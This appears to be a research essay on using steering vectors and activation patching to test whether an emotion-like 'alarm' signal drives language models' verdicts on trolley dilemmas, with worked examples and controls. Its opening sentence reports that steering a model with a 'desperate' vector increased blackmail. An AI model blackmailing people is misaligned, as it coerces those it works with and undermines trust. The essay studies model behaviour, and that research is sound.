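The vectors probably measure more than unpleasantness. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, while "desperate" increased it, which pleasantness or unpleasantness alone can't explain.

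### The competing-target test

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Weilun Xu and Zipeng Sun, October 2026) proposes a way to detect this kind of problem. Experimenters usually compare a steering vector with a random direction, which shows only that the steering vector does more than an arbitrary change of the same size. Xu and Sun instead compare it with a vector built in the same way for a competing target.

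Xu and Sun made vectors for two ethical frameworks: Kantian deontology, which focuses on rules, and act utilitarianism, which focuses on welfare. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B moral situations with either a neutral request for a decision and reasons, or a definition of one framework and a request to apply it. The difference in a model's activity between the two requests was the vector for that framework. They then gave the models eight new situations with only the neutral request, and added one of the vectors while the model answered.

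Another model scored every answer for how well it applied each framework. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, and the total divided by six gave a score, Y, from 0 to 1. The specificity of the Kantian vector is:

Spec(K) = Y_K(Kantian vector) − Y_K(utilitarian vector)

Here Y_K is the Kantian score. Spec(U) is the matching difference in the utilitarian score, with the utilitarian vector first. Xu and Sun report the average of the two differences because, if one vector is simply stronger, it can raise one difference and lower the other.

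For example, suppose the Kantian score is 0.50 without steering, 0.70 with the Kantian vector and 0.66 with the utilitarian vector. The Kantian vector raises the score by 0.20, but its specificity is only 0.04 because the utilitarian vector raises the same score by 0.16. If Spec(U) is 0.02, the average specificity is 0.03.

Xu and Sun decided in advance that a difference of less than 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the six-point scale, would be too small to be useful. They classified a vector pair as below this margin only if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval was below it and a second statistical test agreed. A small sample with a wide interval would therefore leave the question undecided instead of counting as evidence that the vectors are interchangeable.

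They used prompting as a positive control, to check that the scores could distinguish the frameworks. Asking for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's. The two effects differed by 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the model and the instruction.

The vectors moved both scores similarly. In each model, Xu and Sun tested three ways of computing the vectors at two strengths, and all six combinations were below the margin. The highest upper limit was 0.05. At the greater strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 5% of pairs in Llama, 8% in OLMo and 31% in Qwen. After Xu and Sun added 24 more situations, the average specificity of the main type of vector was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen.

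They found a few exceptions when they used larger edits or other layers. Some pairs in OLMo reached the margin, but both vectors in those pairs lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it further. One pair in Llama also reached the margin at a later layer, but the pairs at neighbouring layers did not.

A vector can pass this test. When Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way, each moved answers towards its own tone. At twice their natural size, meaning twice the average difference in activity that the instruction produces, their average specificity was between 0.22 and 0.28.

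The models were fairly small, and a second scoring model agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian scores, though it put the vectors in the same classes. The scores also measure the reasoning in an answer rather than its verdict, so a vector could fail this test and still change a model's verdict on pushing the man. That change just couldn't be attributed to Kantian reasoning in particular. Shi's steering experiment with the rule/consequence direction had no competing framework as a control, so its effect may not be specific to that direction either.

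### Why the two vectors behaved alike

The geometry explains much of the result. The cosine similarity between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was between 0.85 and 0.90, so consider a value in the middle, 0.875, and give each vector a length of 1. Each is then the sum of a part that they share, s, and a part that separates them, d:

- Kantian vector = s + d
- utilitarian vector = s − d

The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to 1. If c is the cosine, the squared length of d is (1 − c)/2 = 0.125/2 = 0.0625, so 6.25% of each vector's squared length is specific to its framework and the other 93.75% is shared. The length of d is 0.25 and the length of s is about 0.97, so adding either vector moves the model almost four times as far in the shared direction as in the direction that distinguishes the frameworks.

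The shared part seems to represent a request to apply an ethical framework, regardless of which one. It closely resembled the vector from an instruction to apply an unnamed framework, and was much less similar to the vector from non-moral text of the same length as the framework definitions. The optimistic and pessimistic vectors had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5, so much more of each was specific to its tone.

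By the same calculation, only about 0.65% of the squared length distinguishes the "afraid" and "scared" vectors in Gemma 2, which have a cosine of 0.987. That small difference hardly matters, since the words mean nearly the same thing. The comparison between fear and sadness is more important. In the invented example with four emotions, the final fear and sadness vectors have a cosine of 0.65, so about 17% of their squared length would distinguish them if both had the same length.

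Emotion vectors have an advantage over the framework vectors because Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average emotion vector from each one. This should remove anything like a general request to be emotional. It won't remove what alarm shares with sadness or disgust, so an alarm vector needs to outperform the vectors for those emotions.

### What an alarm vector would have to do

An experimenter could build an alarm vector from stories in which someone recoils from an ordinary act they were about to perform, such as touching a hot stove. The comparison vectors should come from the same number of stories, on the same range of topics where possible, and the experimenter should average, subtract and clean them in the same way. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction wouldn't be a fair comparison as it stands. They computed it from users' requests, so a difference in effect might come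 from the method instead of the concept.

*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) found that models separate disgust at physical contamination from aversion to people who violate social norms. Disgust at contamination is the better control here, because aversion to norm violations might be the same signal as alarm.

The table shows invented results for two models that accept the sacrifice in the switch case. Each number is the increase in verdict score after the experimenter adds one of the vectors, all at the same size.

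| Vector | What its stories describe | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Someone recoiling from an act | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Sadness | A loss that nobody can undo | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Disgust | Spoiled food or dirt | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| General negativity | An ordinary bad day | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Harmfulness | An injury, described without emotion | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Moral seriousness | A calm discussion of an important duty | 0.4 | 2.2 |
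| Random direction | None | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The alarm vector looks equally successful in both models when compared with the random direction. But in Model B, its effect differs from that of general negativity by only 0.1. In Model A, the closest alternative is harmfulness, and the difference is 1.5. If the experimenter had set a margin of 0.5 beforehand, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of "unacceptable" by about 1.65, Model A's vector would pass and Model B's would fail.

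The experimenter should test the vectors on dilemmas that weren't used to choose them or their strength. To pass, the alarm vector should beat every comparison vector by at least the margin, and the confidence interval for each difference should exclude zero. The alarm vector fails a comparison if the upper limit of its interval is below the margin. Any other result is inconclusive.

Each comparison vector should also affect its own target more than the alarm vector does, just as Xu and Sun scored answers for both frameworks. If the sadness vector is too weak to make the model's writing sadder, finding that the alarm vector changes verdicts more shows very little. Prompting can again serve as a positive control. An instruction to judge the case as someone who instinctively recoils from the act should change the verdict more than an instruction to judge it as someone in mourning. If it doesn't,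 the verdict score may not distinguish alarm from sadness.

Even a vector that passes might only add a currency-like weight against the sacrifice. To qualify as an alarm in Greene's sense, it should also reduce the effect of each additional life saved on the verdict, by more than the comparison vectors do.

The failures would mean different things. If the alarm vector did no better than a vector for sadness or general negativity, unpleasantness would probably be what makes the model object. If it did no better than one for harmfulness, the model might be recognizing harm, which needn't involve emotion. That would be closer to the view that the structure of the case drives the verdict. Moral seriousness is another plausible alternative explanation. When Xu and Sun added only the part that their two vectors shared, answers moved towards the Kantian framework in all three models, but the shift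 was clearly larger than that from a random direction of the same size only in OLMo.

If a vector fails, an experimenter could try removing the part it shares with a competing vector. In the example with four emotions, subtracting the sadness vector from the fear vector gives (0, 0, 2, −2), which has no unpleasantness left. But adding this new vector would also make the model's activity less sad, which might affect the verdict too. The corrected vector may also be weak. When Xu and Sun steered along the direction that separated their two frameworks, an edit of natural size had only about a tenth of the effect of prompting. Larger edits reached a quarter to four tenths of that effect before the answers deteriorated too much.

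Correction can also remove too much. Alarm about killing someone tends to occur along with recognition of harm, so removing everything associated with harm might remove the alarm itself. It would be best to report results for both the original and corrected vectors.

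## Whether adding an emotion or harm signal changes verdicts

The simplest test of a plausible alarm vector is to add it while the model judges the switch case. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test on matched footbridge and switch cases. The closest experiments added emotion through the wording of a prompt or steered models on other moral questions. They suggest that emotion can change a model's verdicts, but sometimes it makes the model more willing to break a moral rule.

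### The steering formula and the dose

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, described an early version of the method. At a chosen layer and token position, the experimenter replaces the residual stream h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the vector.

The same α can produce a small change in one model and a very large one in another, because models and vectors differ in scale. *Echoes of Deeds* therefore sets the strength as a fraction, η, of the residual stream's typical length. If the stream has a typical length of 40 and the vector has a length of 2, then η = 0.10 means a change of length 4, so α = 2.

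Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, also rescale the edited stream to its original length, which can weaken parts of the stream that the added vector didn't change. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Adding the vector (2, 0) gives (5, 4), with a length of about 6.4, and rescaling that gives (3.9, 3.1). The second number has fallen from 4 to 3.1, although the vector added nothing to it. If that number represented how many lives are at stake, later layers would receive a weaker signal about them. Most models rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so a large edit can have this effect even without the extra step. This is a problem here because a veto should also make the verdict less sensitive to the number of lives, so the two effects could be confused.

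The added signal should also be similar in size to changes that normally occur in the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests whether steering still works when the change it makes is the same size as the one a matched prompt produces. In the trolley case, an experimenter could measure how much higher the alarm signal is in the pole version of the footbridge than in the trap-door version, and use that difference as the standard amount to add. If the model objects only at ten times that amount, the result is weak evidence about why it ordinarily objects.

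Experimenters usually have to find the best layer by trial. *Echoes of Deeds* tried every layer except the last, at two token positions, with positive and negative doses. It selected a setting on one set of examples and tested it on another. In seven of eight models, the selected layer was not the one where the direction was easiest to read. Sauter and Schirmer chose their layer by how well a classifier could read it, and their steering worked, so readability can be a useful guide. But choosing the layer by its effect on a separate set of dilemmas would be safer.

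The choice of token positions matters at least as much. *Echoes of Deeds* added its vector at every position in the prompt, which in a trolley story would include the words about the five workers.

### Emotion added through the prompt

An experimenter can also add emotion in words. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 wrote two versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion. For example, a story about buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting one began with "Feeling joy" in the first and "Feeling remorse" in the second. Seven models then rated how acceptable the behaviour was, from 1 to 7.

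Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was largest in Qwen-3-8B, at +1.21 and −1.15 points, and much smaller in GPT-5.1, at +0.12 and −0.24. In two models, however, negative emotions raised the average rating slightly.

A second dataset contained 1,008 claims about what the narrator deserves, in groups of four that differed by only a few words. In one group, the narrator expects their boyfriend to take them to dinner, which is reasonable on their anniversary but not if the narrator has cheated on him. Adding an emotion made models rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 3% to 20% of groups, depending on the model and the emotion. The rate was highest for Llama-3.1-8B with negative emotions.

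These results show that emotional wording can change a moral judgment, even a fairly clear one. They are weaker evidence that an alarm-like signal drives the judgment, because the emotion belongs to the narrator and the model may infer something about the narrator from it. Remorse, for instance, made behaviour more acceptable to the model, and relief made it less so. That makes sense if the model takes remorse as a sign that the narrator regrets the act, but an alarm about the act should not make it seem more acceptable. People may use the same information differently. When four people rated 100 of the situations, their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with positive emotions and 4.07 with negative ones.

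*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) compared emotional prompts with emotion vectors by giving Qwen3-4B choices between a sure sum of money and a gamble. When a prompt told the model to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the expected payoff, so prompted fear looked like a veto. When the researchers added a fear vector instead, the model gambled less than usual but still gambled more as the expected payoff rose, so the vector acted more like one weight among others.

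The paper's examples of the model's reasoning suggest why. With the prompt, the model calculates that gambling has the higher expected value but avoids it because the user wants it to show fear, whereas with the vector, the reasoning itself sounds frightened. Similarly, a model told to feel alarmed about the push might reject it because it is following the instruction, when its internal alarm signal would not have led it to do so.

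Tak and colleagues also had the model rate moral stories. Disgust from either a prompt or a vector raised its condemnation overall. The model still condemned acts more strongly when it rated them as more harmful, as would be expected if disgust acted as a weight. However, the vector effects were smaller and less reliable than the prompt effects, and Qwen3-4B is a small model.

### Suffering that favours breaking the rule

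The alarm Greene describes opposes the sacrifice, but a trolley story can also evoke emotions that favor it. Sauter and Schirmer studied the effect of such emotions using Contextual MoralChoice, their dataset of 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as a rule against killing. In one, the only way to save hostages kidnapped by a gang is to kill its leader. For 138 of the dilemmas, the researchers added a version that vividly describes the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, with details such as terrified screams.

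The study tested 22 models, with 60 answers per scenario to average out the effects of wording and the order of the options. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule when the scenario described suffering vividly, spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, or made the people in need family or friends. The shifts were mostly between 5 and 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect, followed by vivid suffering. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, vivid suffering raised the preference for breaking the rule by 10.5 points, compared with 8.3 for spelling out the benefits.

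The effect of an emotion can depend on whose suffering the prompt emphasizes. Describing the workers' terror might make a model more willing to push the man, while describing the man's terror might make it less willing. Opposite effects could also cancel out. If adding a distress vector to the words about the push raised the verdict score by 1.5 points, and adding it to the words about the workers lowered the score by 1.4, steering the whole prompt might change the score by only 0.1. An experimenter could then easily conclude that distress doesn't affect the verdict.

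Steering the phrases about the push and the workers separately would therefore be better. A vector that moves the score in opposite directions at the two phrases would probably represent general distress, which can count for or against the sacrifice. A vector for alarm about the act should raise the score when added to the phrase about the push and have little effect when added to the one about the workers.

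Sauter and Schirmer also steered Llama-3.1-8B. For each scenario, they subtracted the model's activity on the original version from its activity on the vivid version, both at the last token of the prompt. They then averaged these differences to get a steering vector, which they tested on 32 new scenarios at strengths (α) from −5 to 5. Adding the vector when the model read the vivid versions increased the shift towards breaking the rule. Subtracting it removed the shift, and subtracting more of it reversed the shift. Steering lowered scores on three general benchmarks by 1 to 3 percentage points.

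This is probably the closest anyone has come to the experiment needed here, since the dilemmas include killing to save lives and the vector comes from emotional descriptions. But it isn't clear that the vector represents suffering. The researchers measured activity just before the answer and, when averaging, gave more weight to scenarios in which the vivid version had made the model more willing to break the rule, so the vector could largely represent a readiness to choose the rule-breaking option.

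### Steering moral concepts

Other studies have steered with vectors for moral concepts instead of emotions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used five types of moral concern, which psychologists call foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). The team wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and computed a vector from them. They then steered 14 models as they answered a questionnaire about their values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, scores changed almost linearly with steering strength, rising when the team added the vector and falling when they subtracted it. The team chose each model's steering layer based on how the model responded to different strengths, so the results may look closer to linear than they would at other layers.

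A graded response like this doesn't show that the signal is currency-like, because the questionnaire didn't test whether the signal would override a benefit as that benefit grew.

In the same study, the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B broke down into smaller features, some of which responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. An experimenter could steer with each kind on its own, which could help separate the effect of harm from that of emotion.

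*Echoes of Deeds* measured choices instead of questionnaire answers. In one scenario, a character has received €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or none. The study computed a vector from descriptions of characters' past good deeds, then added it while eight models decided for characters with unremarkable pasts. At η = 0.10, adding the vector raised the probability of the most moral choice by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered that probability by up to 16.4. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the vector had a larger effect than a vector computed from pleasant but morally irrelevant events.

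Adding the vector to Qwen2.5-7B multiplied the odds of the most moral choice by about 12 but raised its probability by only 0.8 percentage points, so reporting only probabilities would have hidden most of the effect.

None of these vectors is an alarm signal, and other closely related studies have similar limits. *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) steered answers to ethical dilemmas towards Kantian or utilitarian thinking. *Do No Harm* steered a model on dilemmas about harm and found that reversing the emphasis of a dilemma changed how well the steering worked. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Windeck, OSullivan and Jakob) used emotion vectors and compared them with deontological and consequentialist directions, but its main experiment used a questionnaire for German voters.

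### An experiment with trolley cases

The missing experiment would cross personal force with the role of the harm, as Greene and colleagues did with people.

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personal force | Push the man off the bridge so that his body stops the trolley | Run along a narrow bridge to a switch, knocking the man off on the way |
| No personal force | Open a trap door so that the man falls and his body stops the trolley | Divert the trolley onto a side track, where it kills the man |

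The footbridge wording in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) would be a good starting point. It makes explicit that the pushed person will die and that the five will die if nobody acts, which leaves a model little room to invent another way out. Yang and colleagues' generator could help produce stories in other settings.

Each story should have versions with 5, 50 and 5,000 lives at stake. A trolley is unlikely to run over 5,000 people, so it could be carrying explosives towards a building, and only the number of people inside would change. Four cases and three numbers give 12 versions of each story, so 50 stories give 600 prompts. Running each prompt at two positive and two negative doses produces 2,400 steered answers per vector. This takes little compute, because calculating the verdict score requires only the probabilities of the model's next word.

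Testing more than two strengths would be better still, because a vector's effect can change direction as its strength increases. *Does GPT-2 Have a Fear Direction?* notes that Anthropic's anger vector produced something qualitatively different from anger at high enough strength. Subtracting a vector may also do less than adding it. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, subtracting the altruism vector had weaker and more variable effects, and it didn't reliably make the model more selfish. A small effect from subtracting alarm would therefore be weak evidence that alarm plays no part in the verdict.

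Researchers should compare the alarm vector's effect with the effects of random vectors of the same size. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* used ten random vectors. With ten, an alarm vector that was no different from a random one would still have a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of producing the largest effect. With 99, that chance would be 1%. The comparison should also include vectors for competing concepts, such as sadness and moral seriousness.

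Some of the stories should also be non-moral, such as one in which the agent can push a suitcase off the bridge to save five others. If adding the alarm vector makes the model's verdict against this as strong as its verdict against pushing the man, the vector has probably made the model less likely to approve of actions in general.

General capability tests can show whether steering has damaged the model. In *Echoes of Deeds*, scores fell by an average of 0.92% at η = 0.10, about the same as with random vectors. A more specific check is to ask the steered model how many people will die if nobody acts. If it gets the number wrong, we can't infer from its verdict how it weighs those lives.

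The same controls for refusals, personas and question wording apply here, along with the method for separating aversion to harm from concern for outcomes. Refusals need particular care because a vector with moral content can change how often a model refuses. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used moral vectors to reduce both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals in *The Straight and Narrow*.

### How a weight and a veto would differ

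The next table uses an invented model to show what might happen when an experimenter adds the signal to the side-track case. Without the signal, each tenfold increase in the number of lives lowers the model's verdict score by 2 points. If the signal is a weight, a given dose adds the same amount to the score whatever the number of lives. If it is a veto, a fixed score of 3 replaces 40% of the ordinary score at the lower dose and 80% at the higher one. For 5,000 lives, where the ordinary score is −8, the higher dose gives 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = 0.8.

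| Lives saved | No edit | Weight, η = 0.05 | Weight, η = 0.10 | Veto, η = 0.05 | Veto, η = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | −4.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | −8.0 | −6.0 | −4.0 | −3.6 | 0.8 |

With five lives at stake, the score is again the same whether the signal is a weight or a veto. With 5,000 lives, the higher dose raises the score by 4 points if the signal is a weight and by 8.8 if it is a veto, because a veto overrides more when more lives are at stake.

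Each row of the veto columns rises in equal steps as the dose increases, so a veto can produce a smooth dose curve. A sudden jump wouldn't prove there is a veto, because the signal might have no effect until it reaches some threshold and then act as an ordinary weight.

The experimenter should examine the results for each story as well as the average. Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a vector that works on average can have very different effects on different prompts. If a veto began at a different dose in each story, the average curve would look gradual even though every story's curve had a jump.

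With yes-or-no answers, a signal that the model merely weighs against the number of lives could look like a veto. If the signal is strong enough, the model might answer "no" to every case, and we couldn't tell whether the number of lives still matters. Tak and colleagues ran into this problem with gambles that could win or lose money. Prompted fear made the model reject every gamble, so they couldn't estimate how it weighed losses against gains. Fear added with a vector caused fewer rejections, and they found that the model required some extra potential gain before it would risk any loss. The verdict score should avoid some of this difficulty.

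Verdicts could also depend less on the number of lives because the edit has obscured the model's information about that number, as in the rescaling example. Random vectors of the same size would then reduce this dependence by a similar amount, so only a larger reduction could count as evidence of a veto.

The negative doses matter more in the footbridge case, where an alarm should already be active. If the alarm acts as a veto, subtracting it should restore the model's sensitivity to the number of lives at stake.

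### Steering the verdict but not the explanation

Experimenters can also use steering to test whether a model invents reasons for its verdict after giving it, as Greene thinks people often do. They add the alarm vector while the model gives a one-word verdict on the side-track case, then stop steering and ask the model for its reasons.

The added vector can influence the model's explanation even after the experimenter stops adding it, because the model stores part of what it computed for earlier tokens and uses it to produce later ones. The cleanest solution is to give an unedited copy of the model the dilemma and the verdict as plain text, and ask it to explain the answer. The word "unacceptable" is then the only trace of the alarm that reaches the copy. If the copy says that the worker has a right not to be sacrificed, that reason played no known part in producing the verdict.

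But the copy would give the same explanations if the experimenter had typed "unacceptable" into the conversation, because the text would be identical. This version of the test therefore shows only whether a model will defend a verdict it didn't reach. To find out whether the model has any access to the real cause, the experimenter should run a second version that keeps the stored activity from the steered stage. If the model is then more likely to mention unease or admit that it can't justify its answer, some information about the cause has probably survived.

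The side-track case is useful because some justifications would be plainly wrong. For example, the worker's death is a side effect, so a model that objects to using him as a means has misdescribed the case. The experimenter should also compare the model's explanations in this case with those it gives for its ordinary objection to pushing the man. If they are much the same, the model's stated reasons are poor evidence of what causes its ordinary objection. Those reasons might still be accurate, since the same reason can be true of one verdict and invented for another.

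An unsteered model's explanations do not necessarily lean towards rights and duties. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 trolley-style problems in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The models reasoned before choosing in one condition and explained their choices afterwards in the other. Another model sorted their reasons into 16 types, such as saving the most lives (consequentialist) and saving the vulnerable (deontological).

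The researchers subtracted the proportion of deontological reasons from the proportion of consequentialist ones. The difference was 0.052 when the models reasoned before deciding and 0.230 when they explained their decisions afterwards, or about 53% and 62% consequentialist reasons. The paper describes the reasoning before a decision as favouring deontological principles, but on this overall average it very slightly favoured consequentialist ones.

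The models gave more consequentialist reasons when they explained their choices afterwards than when they reasoned first, which is the opposite of what someone might expect from Greene's account of people. Yet they saved fewer people when they chose first. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they scored 0.641, compared with 0.792 when they reasoned first. Samway and colleagues suggest that the models were constructing consequentialist justifications for choices they had made by association, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish what caused the choices.

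The study is only roughly comparable to the footbridge dilemma, because nobody in it pushes anyone and the models had to choose a group. If a model refused or answered in the wrong format, the researchers asked again, up to ten times in total. But the study shows that the rationalisation test needs a baseline. The experimenter should collect explanations for unsteered verdicts in the same format, with the verdict first, and check whether the explanations for objections produced by steering contain a higher proportion of deontological reasons than those for the model's other verdicts.

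For this comparison, the experimenter would need to compare many explanations for each verdict, because models tend to mix their reasons. A model could easily appeal to rights in one sentence and to consequences in the next. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason about moral questions in four steps, and only about 17% of the answers kept the same dominant ethical framework throughout.

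## Whether removing or exchanging the signal changes verdicts

To find out whether a model's ordinary objection to pushing the man depends on an alarm signal, an experimenter has to remove the signal from the footbridge case or replace it with the signal from a case the model accepts. Adding alarm can't show this. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published either experiment on matched trolley cases. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* provides the closest look inside a model answering trolley prompts, but it only observed the model's activity. The most active neuron with an ethics-related description typically ranked third by activation on those prompts, compared with ninth on other moral prompts. The paper notes that a high rank doesn't establish that a neuron affects the verdict.

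### Formulas for removing and exchanging a signal

Let h be the residual stream at one token and layer, and let v be the alarm direction, scaled to a length of 1. The alarm value, p, is the dot product of the two: multiply each number in h by the matching number in v and add up the results. Each of these edits gives the alarm a new value and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged:

- Removing the signal sets its value to zero: h′ = h − pv
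- Fixing the signal sets it to its average value, m: h′ = h + (m − p)v
- Exchanging the signal gives the footbridge run the value from the switch run: h′ = h + (p_switch − p)v

Suppose the stream in the footbridge run is (5, 5) and v is (0.6, 0.8). The alarm value is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. If the alarm value in the switch run is 4, the exchange adds −3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the footbridge stream. This gives (3.2, 2.6), which has an alarm value of 4.

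*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses the exchange formula as a narrower form of activation patching. The formula exchanges one value, whereas the experiment on the Knobe effect replaced everything a component had computed.

Zero may look like the natural value for "no alarm", but a large part of a model's activity is similar on every prompt, so even a calm story could easily have an alarm value of 4. Suppose the values across many ordinary dilemmas have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If an edit sets them all to a constant c, the average squared change is

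1.5² + (5 − c)²

Setting c to the average makes the second term zero and leaves 2.25. Setting c to zero gives 27.25, about twelve times as much. By this measure, the average disturbs the model less than any other constant.

The average, m, has to come from a suitable set of prompts. Averaging over footbridge cases alone would give an m of about 7, and fixing the signal there would leave the alarm fully in place. Averaging over an equal mix of cases that the model accepts and rejects would remove the difference in signal between them. Using the average from switch cases would lower the footbridge alarm further, to the switch level.

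### Matching the two prompts

Exchanging the signal at every token requires each token in one prompt to have a counterpart in the other. The standard footbridge and switch stories have different lengths and describe different objects, so the experimenter can only exchange values at the tokens of the closing question. Later layers can still read the original alarm from the story's earlier tokens, so the test may understate the signal's importance.

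Swapping two words gives a better pair. Suppose both versions first explain that a man is standing at the edge of a footbridge, on a trap door that a lever opens. They then differ in one sentence:

- Dana uses a pole to push the man beside the lever.
- Dana uses a pole to push the lever beside the man.

Both versions continue with "The man falls onto the track, and his body stops the trolley." Dana applies personal force to the man only in the first version. If the tokenizer encodes "man" and "lever" as one token each, the prompts have the same length and differ at only two positions. The experimenter can then exchange the alarm values between the two prompts at each position from the swapped words onward.

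A second pair of versions could serve as a placebo. Dana pushes a crate beside a barrel in one version and a barrel beside a crate in the other, and neither push affects anyone. Exchanging the alarm value between the two versions should barely change the verdicts.

Small changes in wording can still change several moral facts at once. *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* (Liga and Yu, 2025) uses pairs such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". These sentences differ by one word, but the second lie has a different motive and much lower stakes. Fränken and colleagues list other factors that influence people's judgments, including what the agent knew, whether the harm was inevitable, whether the agent acted or failed to act, and how severe the outcome was. A pair meant to isolate personal force should keep all of these the same.

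The prompts should also avoid the phrase "the Trolley Problem". *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* warns that the name may trigger answers the model learned in training, and includes a prompt that describes the situation without naming it. If a model is repeating a familiar answer, exchanging its alarm value will show little about how it judges a new case.

### A worked exchange

Suppose an invented model has a verdict score of +2.0 for the footbridge and −1.0 for the switch, so it objects to the push and accepts the switch. The gap between the scores is 3.0. Both prompts end with the same question, and the experimenter gives the footbridge run the alarm values from the switch run at those tokens. The footbridge score falls to +0.5. The share of the gap that the signal carries is

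(2.0 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 0.5

so the alarm accounts for half of it. The model still objects to the push, but much less strongly.

The exchange changes the alarm value by 3, from 7 to 4. As a control, the experimenter moves the stream the same distance in a random direction, and the score falls only to +1.85, a drop of 5% of the gap. Swapping the two runs' values along a random direction would be too weak a control, because the runs may hardly differ in that direction and the swap would then barely change the stream.

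This example also shows why setting the alarm to zero can mislead. If the score changes in proportion to the alarm value, by 0.5 points per unit, this edit would lower the footbridge score by 3.5, to −1.5, which is below the switch score. The signal would seem to account for 117% of the gap between the two scores, because the edit also removed alarm that both cases share.

The experimenter should then reverse the exchange and insert the alarm values from the footbridge run into the switch run. The table shows what three kinds of model might do.

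| Role of the alarm | Footbridge score with the switch's alarm | Switch score with the footbridge's alarm |
|---|---|---|
| It adds to the objection by itself | +0.5 (50%) | +0.5 (50%) |
| It works only together with another signal | +0.5 (50%) | −0.7 (10%) |
| Another signal can take its place | +1.7 (10%) | +0.5 (50%) |
| None (random direction) | +1.85 (5%) | −0.85 (5%) |

If models resemble people, the second row seems most likely, and an experimenter who tested only the switch case would wrongly conclude that alarm hardly matters. When signals interact in this way, their separate shares don't have to add up to 100%.

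Repeating the exchange with 5,000 lives at stake would help show whether the alarm acts as a weight or a veto. Removing the alarm would still lower the footbridge score by 1.5 if it acts as a weight, but by more, perhaps 5, if it acts as a veto.

The share also depends on which layer the experimenter patches. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) calculates a similar measure, the proportion of the difference between two runs that a patch removes. It searched every layer for the largest effect on each prompt, and the average maximum was 1.000 in seven of the models it tested. The paper treats this as evidence that a strong causal route exists, but cautions against concluding that every layer takes part equally. As with steering, the trolley experiment should choose the layer on one set of dilemmas and report the share from another. The paper also limits its measure to between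 0 and 1. The trolley experiment should report the raw share, because a negative value or one well above 1 would suggest that the edit did something unexpected.

### How these edits can mislead

Removing a signal can have little effect because other parts of the model compensate. For example, removing the alarm signal might lower the verdict score by 1.5 at first, but a later component that is normally inactive might then add back 1.1, so the experimenter would see a fall of only 0.4. To check for this, the experimenter can find later components whose output grows after the removal, hold them at their original output, and repeat the edit. If the score now falls by 1.5, compensation explains the small original effect. Holding every later component fixed would be a mistake, because some of them may normally turn the alarm signal into an objection.

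A patch can also change the verdict by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a very small network that returns whatever number it receives. An input of x produces three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

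With an input of 1, the internal numbers are (1, 0, 1). The experimenter exchanges the value along a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, taking the new value from a run with an input of 3. The internal numbers become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The network appears to store its input along this direction, but the patch did not change the third number. The first number differed between the runs, and because the direction mixes it with the second, the patch changed the second number too, which activated a normally inactive pathway.

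They found the same problem in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. When a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and that John then gave some milk to someone, the model completes it with "Mary". They searched one of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, for a direction that carried the order of the names. Exchanging the value along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. But when they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%, and exchanging the whole layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

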